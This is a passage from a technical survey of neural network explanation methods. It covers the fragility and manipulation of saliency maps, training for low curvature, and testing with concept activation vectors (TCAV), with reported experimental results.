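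Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used each explanation method to predict whether increasing the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The researchers suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler.

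Integrated gradients may have failed partly because a high attribution was taken as evidence that increasing the feature raises the output. This can be wrong even for a linear model if the feature is below its baseline value, as the example x1 − x2 in the first section showed. That may explain why a baseline at each feature's minimum generally did better than one at its mean, since no feature is below its minimum. Dividing each attribution by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline would solve this problem, but not the one in the theorem, which applies to every way of reading the attributions.

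They recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs. In their example, the question is whether changing ten features by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, for a model whose steepness is at most 1. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this is practical for a few features but not for every pixel of an image.

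### Assumptions that make explanations informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines what one has to assume about a model before an explanation can be useful. It calls an explanation informative if it tells the user something new about the model's behaviour, given what the user already knew. With weak assumptions or none, common explanations are not informative. They become informative if the user knows that the model is simple or that its output is stable under small changes. The paper conjectures that a model has useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple.

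Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds if the model's steepness is limited. In the example, a limit of 3 still allows both A and B. A strong enough limit on curvature does help. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the baseline is a distance D away, the average slope along the path differs from the slope at the input by at most LD/2. If the average slope is larger than this in magnitude, it must have the same sign as the local slope. B has a kink, so no such limit applies to it. For a real network, the bound is useful only if the baseline is close or the curvature is low, and in those cases the gradient at the input would already give a fairly good prediction.

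Even perfect explanations of individual models may not yield one feature ranking that is faithful to all of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes that equally good models can rely on different features. If two features carry almost the same information, one trained model may rely mainly on the first and another on the second, so no single ranking is faithful to both.

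## How stable are the derivatives, and can training steady them?

A change to an image too small to see can rearrange its saliency map while the prediction stays the same. This happens when the network's output is strongly curved, so the gradient changes direction quickly between nearby inputs. Averaging or smoothing produces steadier maps of the same network, while special training makes the network's gradients themselves change less. But stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. In one experiment, the most faithful explanation of photographs was also the least stable.

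### Stable outputs and stable gradients

A gradient's size doesn't determine its stability. A linear classifier with large weights, for example, has a large but stable gradient. The output of 0.0001 sin(100x) stays between −0.0001 and 0.0001, and its gradient is small but unstable, swinging from 0.01 to −0.01 as x goes from 0 to about 0.03.

The two-input ReLU network from the first section has a kink between the points (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01). At the first point, the output is 3.01 and the gradient is (1, 5), so x2 appears five times as important as x1. At the second, the output is almost the same, 3.03, but the gradient is (3, 3), so the inputs appear equally important.

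### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such changes deliberately. They chose a measure of how much an image's map had changed, such as the shift in the map's centre of mass. They then adjusted every pixel slightly in the direction that increased this measure, and repeated this 300 times. No pixel could change by more than a fixed limit, which was at most 8 brightness levels in the examples they show. They kept the image whose map had changed most among those that the network still assigned to the original class.

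Plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all proved vulnerable in tests on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly, although integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck after the attack, but the explanation now marked a cloud above it as the most important region.

Even when each pixel moved up or down by 8 levels at random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods. This measure exaggerates what a viewer would notice, since the random noise, unlike the deliberate changes, left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

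Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose in advance what the new map should look like. They adjusted an image x′, starting from the original x, to minimise

‖map(x′) − target map‖² + γ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the network's outputs where they were, and γ sets the balance between them. This method gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat, and produced another map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

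They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each, using the ImageNet classifier VGG-16. The altered maps closely resembled their targets, the altered images looked almost the same as the originals, and no classification changed. The vector of class probabilities typically changed by only about 0.001. Three other network architectures gave similar results.

One can also manipulate explanations by changing the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that when data lie on a surface, a model's outputs there don't constrain its derivatives at right angles to the surface. Suppose x2 is zero in all realistic data. The models x1 and x1 + 10x2 then give the same output for every realistic input, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 10). Someone could therefore hide a model's reliance on one feature by giving a much larger derivative to a feature that never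 varies.

### Why curvature makes maps unstable

For a small change δ to the input, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues apply this to a simple model, g(w · x), which computes a weighted sum and then bends it. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the gradient changes, relative to its size, by

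ε (|w1| + … + |wn|) g″ / g′

This grows with the number of inputs, as in the linearity argument for adversarial examples. But the gradient of this model always points along w, so a change in its length doesn't affect the relative importance of the pixels. A network needs at least two units that bend in different places to change their relative importance.

Dombrowski and colleagues therefore study the gradient's direction. The inputs that have the same output as x form a surface. Because the output is constant along this surface, the gradient is perpendicular to it. A manipulation that keeps the output fixed moves x along the surface, so the gradient's direction changes only if the surface curves.

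Let n = ∇f / ‖∇f‖ be the gradient scaled to length one. For a step along the surface in a direction u of length one,

rate of change of n = (part of Hu that lies along the surface) / ‖∇f‖

The largest possible size of this rate is the surface's largest principal curvature, λ. Adding up the changes along the shortest route on the surface, of length d, gives

‖n(x′) − n(x)‖ ≤ λd

where λ is now the largest value anywhere near x. For x1² + x2², for example, the surfaces of constant output are circles. On a circle of radius 0.1 the curvature is 10, so moving 0.1 along it can change n by at most 1. The actual change is 0.96.

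The bound also explains why similar images can have very different maps. Two points on a strongly folded surface can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. The bound divides the Hessian by the length of the gradient, so the gradient's direction can turn especially fast where the gradient is small.

### Replacing ReLU with a smooth function

At the kinks of a ReLU network, the curvature is infinite and the bound is useless. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation:

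softplus(z) = log(1 + e^(βz)) / β

Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its second derivative is at most β/4. Every term of the network's Hessian contains one of these second derivatives, multiplied by weights and by slopes no greater than 1. The Hessian is therefore at most β times a constant C that depends on the weights. If the gradient's length is at least c along the route, this gives

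‖n(x′) − n(x)‖ ≤ βCd / c

A smaller β gives a tighter bound. In β-smoothing, the original ReLU network still makes the predictions, while a copy with softplus units and a β of about 1 produces the map. This smoothing largely recovered the original maps from manipulated images. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps also did less damage than attacks on ordinary maps.

For a network with one layer, β-smoothing equals SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise. In deeper networks the two methods give similar-looking maps, but β-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

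The smoothed map is the gradient of the copy, whose predictions may differ from those of the network in use. At z = 0, for example, softplus with β = 1 outputs 0.69, while ReLU outputs 0. Dombrowski and colleagues also observed that with small β the gradient maps began to resemble those of guided backpropagation, which hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. Smoothing can therefore make a map harder to manipulate but also a less direct description of the model.

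### Is the explanation wrong or the model fragile?

Ghorbani and colleagues think the maps differ because the network itself is fragile, and they do not conclude that saliency methods are broken. The gradient correctly gives the network's response to tiny changes at both the original image and the altered one. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) likewise argues that new explanation methods are not enough and that the models have to improve. Dombrowski and colleagues consider users such as a doctor who relies on a map when making a clinical decision. An unstable map is a problem for that user even if every derivative in it is correct.

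Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, provide two measures that help to settle this. Let Φ(x) be the explanation, a list of scores for the inputs. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effect of removing a change I from the input:

infidelity = average over I of [I · Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Max-sensitivity measures the stability of the explanation itself:

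max-sensitivity = largest ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ for any y within a distance r of x

A low max-sensitivity is easy to achieve, since an explanation that is the same for every input scores zero, the best possible value. Yeh and colleagues also acknowledge that a faithful explanation of a sensitive model may have to be sensitive too.

They prove, however, that if an explanation varies much more than the model's output does, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. Suppose covering part of either of two almost identical images changes the model's output by almost the same amount. If the images' maps predict different changes, at least one prediction must be wrong. This is consistent with Ghorbani and colleagues, because both gradients can be right about tiny changes even if one or both mispredict the effect of covering part of the image.

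The size of the change can thus affect which explanation has the lower infidelity. For the previous section's straight line with a tiny ripple, the gradient has the lower infidelity for a step of 0.0001, and SmoothGrad does for a step of 0.1.

### Does smoothing improve fidelity?

Yeh and colleagues measured both quantities on images, with and without SmoothGrad. For the results below, they multiplied gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, and changed the images by removing square patches. They computed the explanation labelled "Optimised for patches" by minimising infidelity for these same changes.

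| Explanation | Digits: max-sensitivity | Digits: infidelity | ImageNet: max-sensitivity | ImageNet: infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.26 | 1.72 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Optimised for patches | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

On the digits, smoothing lowered both max-sensitivity and infidelity. On ImageNet, it halved max-sensitivity but barely changed infidelity. The optimised explanation had by far the lowest infidelity on ImageNet, as expected from how it was made, but also the highest max-sensitivity. Stability and fidelity can improve together, but improving one does not reliably improve the other.

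A test with 16 people gave a similar result. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures of birds and frogs with captions. One classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption, and participants had to tell from an explanation which of the two a classifier used. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, 50% with smoothed gradients and 53% with integrated gradients, all close to guessing. With an explanation that minimised infidelity for removing the picture or the caption, they were right 88% of the time. The study was small, and the last method had the advantage of being given the two regions to compare.

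### Enlarging the linear regions

Instead of smoothing the explanation, one can train the network to have steadier gradients. Lee and colleagues do this for ReLU networks by enlarging the margin, the distance from an input to the nearest boundary where a unit switches on or off. Their starting point is to minimise, over all training examples,

loss − λ × (smallest |z| / ‖∇z‖ of any unit)

where z is the number a unit receives and λ sets how much the margin counts. This is hard to optimise, because only the nearest unit matters and the ratio can grow without limit as ‖∇z‖ shrinks.

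They simplify it using the fact that a ReLU unit's scale is arbitrary. If a unit's input z is 0.2 and the gradient ∇z has length 0.4, the distance to the unit's boundary is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by 5 and dividing its outgoing weights by 5 raises z to 1 and ‖∇z‖ to 2, but leaves the distance and the network's output unchanged. As long as no unit receives exactly zero on a training example, one can rescale every unit so that |z| is at least 1 on all the training data. The distance is then at least 1/‖∇z‖, so shrinking ‖∇z‖ pushes the boundary away.

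Their final objective replaces the strict requirement with a penalty for falling short of 1, and averages over many units instead of using only the nearest:

loss + λ × average over units of [‖∇z‖² + C max(0, 1 − |z|)]

The average can include every unit or only those with the largest penalties. C sets the weight of the second term. Like a support vector machine, the method keeps data points away from boundaries, but these boundaries separate linear regions instead of classes, and the method needs no labels. For large images, the method estimates the gradient lengths from a random sample of input coordinates.

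Lee and colleagues trained four-layer networks to classify handwritten digits and measured the results on 10,000 test images:

| Training | Accuracy | Median margin | Linear regions containing test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| Margin penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| Margin penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The median margin became about 15 times as large with no loss of accuracy, and about 50 times as large with a loss of one percentage point. In the last network, some linear regions contained similar-looking digits from different classes, such as a 1 and a 7.

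The regions are still tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.0297 allows one pixel to change by about 7 of 255 brightness levels, or all 784 pixels to change by about a quarter of a level each. A visible change to the whole image would cross region boundaries.

Computing the margin on larger photographs took too much computation, so Lee and colleagues looked for the greatest change in the gradient when each pixel moved by up to 8/256. They tested an 18-layer network on 1,024 images from the Caltech-256 collection. The penalty reduced the median change by only about 6%, but it reduced the largest change for any image by 29%. Accuracy was practically the same, at 80.8% compared with 80.7%. Only about 40 of the images with distorted gradients changed class in either network, so someone who checked only the predictions would miss most of this instability.

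### Penalising the error of the linear prediction

Other training methods aim for linearity over a chosen distance, regardless of how many kinks lie within it. Most of them come from research on adversarial examples, and apply to the gradient of the loss. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest error of the linear prediction when each input may change by up to ε:

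γ(x) = largest |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|

By definition, the loss ℓ can rise by at most |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(x), so they add both terms to the training objective, with δ set to the change that produces the largest error. The first term discourages a large gradient, and the second discourages a nonlinear response.

They compared this with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified 86.3% of the ordinary images correctly and 52.8% under the strongest attack. Adversarial training of the same architecture gave 85.3% and 49.8%. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty to keep adversarial training from suddenly failing, which can happen when each attack is computed in a single step to save compute.

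A low γ at one image does not guarantee that nearby images have similar gradients. For example, at a peak of 0.01 sin(1000x), the derivative is zero and a linear prediction is never wrong by more than 0.02, but a short distance away the derivative is 10.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, penalise the change in the gradient directly:

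‖∇ℓ(x + hv) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

The direction v follows the signs of the gradient, because the loss tends to curve most strongly in that direction. The step h has to be finite, since the logits of a ReLU network have no curvature except at the kinks. Twenty rounds of this training raised the accuracy of an 18-layer network on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 0% to 36.3%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 94.9% to 81.2%. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images to 43.7% and lowered it on ordinary images to 79.4%. It also made the loss much less curved.

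### Low curvature without small gradients

These penalties make it hard to tell whether a network has become more linear or just less steep. Halving a function halves its Hessian, although its shape stays the same. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide by the length of the gradient:

normalised curvature = ‖H‖ / ‖∇f‖

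with a tiny number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For a small step δ, the gradient changes, relative to its length, by at most about ‖δ‖ times this curvature.

These networks use softplus-like units, shifted so that they output zero at zero. Training adjusts each layer's β while penalising large values, and the method also limits how much the other layers can stretch their input. The table shows results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The attacks could change each image by a total length of at most 0.1.

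| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 69.5 | 77.3% | 39.7% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70.4 | 77.4% | 38.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89.5 | 77.2% | 61.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25.3 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| Penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% |
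| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 63.8 | 77.0% | 64.7% |

The second row shows that a network can have one kind of stability without the other. The low-curvature network has a much steadier gradient than the standard one, but the gradient is just as large and the network is almost as easy to attack. Resistance to attacks comes from shortening the gradient. A simpler method, softplus units with a penalty on large weights, reduced the curvature as much as the low-curvature design alone.

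The penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lowered accuracy by about one percentage point here, compared with nearly 14 in their own experiment. The dataset differs, and this version defended against much smaller attacks, so how much accuracy is lost probably depends on the distance over which the gradients are meant to stay steady.

Srinivas and colleagues also added random noise to images and measured how much the gradient changed relative to its length. The change was about ten times smaller in their low-curvature networks than in standard ones. A step of length 0.001 can change the gradient by roughly 27% when the curvature is 271, and by about 2.5% when it is 25.3.

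Over larger distances, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a CIFAR image by one brightness level is a step of length 0.22. Multiplying that by 25.3 gives a possible change in the gradient of more than five times its own length. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows how to compute an upper limit on a network's curvature over all inputs and penalise that limit during training.

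### Are trained gradients more faithful?

The case for faithfulness is stronger for low-curvature training than for smoothing. Smoothing replaces the gradient with an average but leaves the network's curvature unchanged. Low-curvature training reduces that curvature, which both steadies the gradient and makes its predictions accurate over a longer distance. Yeh and colleagues report that adversarial training lowered both the max-sensitivity and the infidelity of gradient explanations.

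But after retraining, the gradient describes a different network. Retraining may change which features the network uses, so a clear map of the retrained network is not evidence about the original. A gradient that accurately predicts the effect of slightly brightening pixels may also mispredict the effect of removing an object. Most experiments on these training methods measured attacks or changes in the gradient, so they don't show whether the gradient is accurate for changes as large as removing an object.

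A proven limit on a network's curvature also gives the user an assurance that a clean-looking map does not. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, an explanation is useful only if the user has prior knowledge about the model, and a curvature limit resembles such knowledge.

*Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) found a related instability in explanations made by perturbing the input. Classifiers that used different measures of distance between data points could perform about equally well but have different explanations. The paper recommends reporting the distance measure and checking how much the explanation depends on it.

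Low-curvature training is harder to apply to language models because Srinivas and colleagues' method covers convolutional and fully connected layers but not attention. Ordinary training may also work against low curvature, since Janiak and colleagues found that the jumps between activation plateaus became sharper with longer training and in larger language models.

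## How is a model's sensitivity to a human concept measured?

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures whether a classifier's logit for a class, such as "zebra", rises when the network's activations move in a direction that represents a human concept, such as "striped". Users define the concept with example images. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the logit's directional derivative along the concept direction is positive. The score matched an approximate ground truth in a controlled experiment, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is. It can also be high when changing the concept in an image leaves the prediction unchanged.

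### From example images to a direction

A saliency map shows the sensitivity to each pixel, but it can't answer a question about stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore proposed taking the derivative along a concept direction inside the network:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images.
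2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations of one chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations with a flat boundary.
4. Take the vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the side of the concept images, and scale it to length one. This is the concept activation vector (CAV), v.
5. For each image of the class, compute the derivative of the class logit along v.

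If a is the layer's activation for an image, and h(a) is the logit that the rest of the network computes from it, the derivative is

S = ∇h(a) · v

One backward pass per image gives the gradient needed for every concept at that layer. The derivative is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees.

The method works without retraining the network, even for concepts that are not among its labels. For some concepts, 30 images from a search engine were enough.

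To check whether CAVs matched the intended concepts, Kim and colleagues tested the linear classifiers on images held out from training. Accuracy was high in every layer for simple concepts such as colours, but for objects and people it was higher in later layers. They also sorted images by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" concept, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the example photographs contained suits and ties. A CAV thus reflects whatever distinguishes the example images, which may not be the concept the user intended.

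### One score for a whole class

The TCAV score summarises the derivatives for all the images of a class:

TCAV score = (number of class images with S > 0) / (number of class images)

A score near 1 means a small push towards the concept would raise the logit for almost every image. A score near 0.5 means the push has no consistent effect. A score near 0 usually means the push would lower the logit, but Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that derivatives of exactly zero affect the score the same way as negative ones.

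The table shows made-up derivatives of the zebra logit for five images:

| Concept | Derivatives | TCAV score | Mean derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 5/5 = 1 | 0.14 |
| Grassy background | 6, 5, 4, −1, −2 | 3/5 = 0.6 | 2.4 |

The score ranks stripes first because their influence is consistent, although the background has a stronger effect on every image. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could account for magnitude.

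The score is also always 0 or 1 when the rest of the network is linear. In the two-input network from the first section, the logit is 3h1 − 2h2, where h1 and h2 are the hidden activations. Along a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), the derivative is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.2 for every input, so the score is 1. Turning the CAV by only 7 degrees, to (0.5, 0.87), changes the derivative to about −0.2 and the score to 0.

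Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, observed that scores for a related method moved further from the neutral value in layers closer to the output, and attributed this to the smaller number of nonlinear steps remaining after those layers. Kim and colleagues read scores in late layers as evidence of a more direct influence on the prediction, but an extreme score there may only show that few nonlinear steps remain.

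### The significance test

Even a random set of images produces a CAV. To detect meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues keep the concept images and retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They compute a TCAV score for each run and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They set this number to two, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

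Practice varies, but Li's textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* recommends at least ten random sets and a correction for the number of concepts tested. Li compares the scores with those from CAVs trained with random images in place of the concept images, rather than with 0.5.

An effect can be statistically significant but small. Suppose 500 scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so the mean is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and passes the test. But a score of 0.52 means that positive derivatives barely outnumber the others.

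TCAV can also give a significant result for an irrelevant concept. The concept's CAV is rarely at exactly 90 degrees to the gradients, and if the gradients for a class are similar, a small deviation from 90 degrees can give most of the derivatives the same sign. Pfau and colleagues tested two pairs that seemed unrelated, colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks, in five layers of the classifier GoogLeNet. Both pairs had a significant effect in every layer.

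They suggest a permutation test instead. It shuffles the labels that mark which images show the concept, trains CAVs on the shuffled data, and counts how often their scores are at least as extreme as the real one. They combined this test with a different sensitivity measure, the change in the class probability after a step of fixed length along the CAV. For sharks, before correction for multiple tests, the false positive rates were:

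| Sensitivity measure | t-test | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 100% | 60% |
| Finite step | 93% | 13% |

After correction, the finite step with the permutation test gave no false positives. Nobody knows for certain that the network doesn't use texture to recognise sharks, so some of the results counted as false positives may not be errors. But a test can't separate relevant concepts from irrelevant ones if every concept comes out significant.

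### Comparing related concepts

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. To tell such concepts apart, Kim and colleagues train the classifier on one concept against the other instead of against random images, which produces a relative CAV. With more than two concepts, they train it on one concept against all the others combined, such as "striped" against dotted and meshed textures.

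A relative CAV points from one concept towards another, so the derivative along it compares the two concepts' effects on a logit. Suppose the directions for "striped" and "dotted" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the gradient of the logit is (−1, −3). Moving towards either concept lowers the logit, but the derivative along the relative direction from dotted to striped, (1, −1)/√2, is (−1 + 3)/√2, or about 1.4. A high relative score therefore shows that stripes increase the logit relative to dots, but not that stripes raise it on their own.

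### Results on image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception v3. Many results matched common sense, with high scores for "red" in fire engines, "striped" in zebras and "Siberian husky" in dogsleds. Others pointed to biases in the training images. For example, "female" was highly relevant to aprons, and a concept for one racial group was relevant to ping-pong balls. Of the concepts they tried for dumbbells, "arms" scored highest. This agreed with earlier visualisations, where a picture generated for the dumbbell class included an arm.

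In one layer, "dotted" received a high score for zebras but failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, stripes were always the most important texture. In a similar example from Li, "striped" and "zigzagged" passed the test for zebras and "dotted" did not. Zebras are not obviously zigzagged, and Pfau and colleagues note that nobody knows whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise them. Agreement with common sense is weak evidence for the method, because a network may not use the features people expect.

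Kim and colleagues therefore built a dataset for which they could estimate the right answer. It contained pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each image. They trained four networks, each with a different probability that a random word replaced the correct caption. A network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which it used, they measured its accuracy on images without captions. For each class, they made one CAV from the pictures and another from captions with all the other pixels shuffled.

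For cabs, all four networks remained accurate without captions, and the score for the picture concept was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the share of wrong captions during training, and so did the score for the picture concept. The TCAV scores thus agreed with the approximate ground truth, though the test covered only four networks. High accuracy without captions shows that a network can classify from the picture alone, but it doesn't show that the network would ignore a misleading caption.

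In the same setting, 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk interpreted saliency maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each participant completed six tasks about one network. In each task, they looked at four images with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. Participants correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. No participants saw TCAV scores, so the study does not establish that people would interpret those more accurately.

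### A medical example

Kim and colleagues also tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use for that grade and a low score to an irrelevant sign.

For grade 1, however, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also received a relatively high score. The model often graded mild cases as grade 2, and the doctor who reviewed the results wanted it to give these aneurysms less weight when identifying grade 1.

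This is a useful lead, but the score alone does not explain the error. A positive derivative means that moving towards these aneurysms raises the logit for grade 1. The aneurysms would cause the model to overestimate the grade only if they raised the logit for grade 2 more. The derivative of the difference between the two logits would test this.

### Reading out a concept and responding to it

Kim and colleagues cite recent work using "local linearity" as support for their approach. This work mainly shows that a linear classifier can identify concepts from a layer's activations. As the first section explained, this does not show that the output responds linearly to those activations.

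In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer of a network to predict an image's class. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the pixels to 31% after the last block. They compare probes to thermometers, because probes measure the activations without affecting the model. This also means that probes don't show how the output would respond to a change in the activations. In a small network for handwritten digits, the first layers reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2% before the network was trained, so information can be easy to read from a layer even if the network has not learned to use it.

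*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured how well individual hidden units match concepts such as objects and textures, not how the output responds to those units. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that the images with the highest activations along a random direction often look alike. It also reported adversarial examples and described the mapping from input to output as "fairly discontinuous". Goodfellow and colleagues later attributed adversarial examples to excessive linearity, so these examples do not settle how linear the response is.

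If a linear classifier identifies the concept accurately in new images, the layer contains information about the concept. The derivative shows whether moving the layer's activations slightly along the CAV would raise the logit. It predicts the effect of a larger move only if the logit changes almost linearly over that distance.

A claim about images also requires assuming that adding the concept to a picture moves the activation mainly along the CAV. If adding stripes changes the activation by Δ and the response is linear, the logit changes by ∇h · Δ, but TCAV uses the CAV in place of Δ. For example, suppose the gradient is (2, −3), the CAV is (1, 0) and the actual change is (1, 1). The derivative along the CAV is 2, but the logit changes by 2 − 3 = −1, so the prediction has the wrong sign even though the network is linear.

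Pfau and colleagues compared concept sensitivities with the effects of real changes to images. They trained a network on pictures of lymph node tissue in which they had raised the contrast of the cancerous samples, so that the network could learn to use contrast as a clue. They then changed the contrast of each image by 3% and recorded the change in the prediction. The finite step along the CAV ranked 92% of image pairs correctly by sensitivity, compared with 45% for TCAV, which is no better than chance.

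Their own results cast doubt on their conclusion that the first-order approximation failed even for this small change. The average effect of the finite step grew in proportion to its length, from 0.00002 for a length of 0.1 to 0.002 for a length of 10, and the shortest steps still ordered 81% of pairs correctly. The derivative of the same class probability should therefore have done about as well as the shortest steps. A more likely cause is that their version of TCAV used the cosine similarity between the gradient and the CAV, which divides the derivative by the gradient's length and so discards much of the difference in sensitivity between images.

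In a second test, which used pictures of clothes with artificial textures, the finite step ordered only 64% of pairs correctly, and TCAV ordered 53%. Changing the texture moved the activations in different directions for different images, so no single CAV could represent the change well.

### When the image itself changes

A TCAV score of 0.8 for stripes means that a small push towards stripes would raise the zebra logit for 80% of the zebra images, whether or not they contain stripes. Li interprets it less precisely, as meaning that stripes positively influence 80% of the zebra predictions. A zebra photographed from too far away for its stripes to be visible may have a positive derivative, because stripes would help the network recognise it. A clearly striped zebra may have a derivative of zero if its logit has levelled off. The linear classifier behind the CAV is a better test of whether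 a concept is present, since it places each activation on one side of its boundary.

A high score also doesn't show that the prediction would change if the concept did. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, tested this with images of a single red or green bar. Networks had to decide whether the bar was horizontal or vertical. In the training data, colour was correlated with orientation to varying degrees. Because the researchers could recolour any bar and leave everything else the same, they could measure the true effect of colour as the average change in the predicted probability:

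| Horizontal bars that were red | Vertical bars that were red | True effect of colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

TCAV measures the share of derivatives that are positive, not the average change in probability, so the last three rows do not show that it is wrong. The first row is a more serious problem, because the network ignored colour but the score was well above the neutral 0.5. In another example, where 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical ones were red, the score was 1 even though the network again ignored colour.

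Goyal and colleagues suspect that TCAV gave misleading results because colour and orientation were correlated. Suppose a layer has one activation for colour and another for orientation, and the logit equals the orientation activation. If red examples are more often horizontal, the CAV for red might be (0.98, 0.2). The logit's derivative along the CAV is then 0.2 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, even though changing the colour alone doesn't affect the logit.

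In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on text. Crowdworkers rewrote restaurant reviews to change the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep the rest the same. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to predict star ratings and recorded how its predictions changed. For instance, changing a negative opinion of the food to a positive one raised the predicted rating by an average of 1.9 stars.

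They then compared these changes with the estimates of several explanation methods, including a version of TCAV that kept the size of each derivative. A simple baseline did better. It found another real review with the desired combination of opinions and used the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews as its estimate. TCAV was at a disadvantage because it received no information about whether an edit made the opinion positive, made it negative or removed it. Still, the edits were large changes, and a derivative along a fixed direction did not predict their effects well.

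### Uses beyond images

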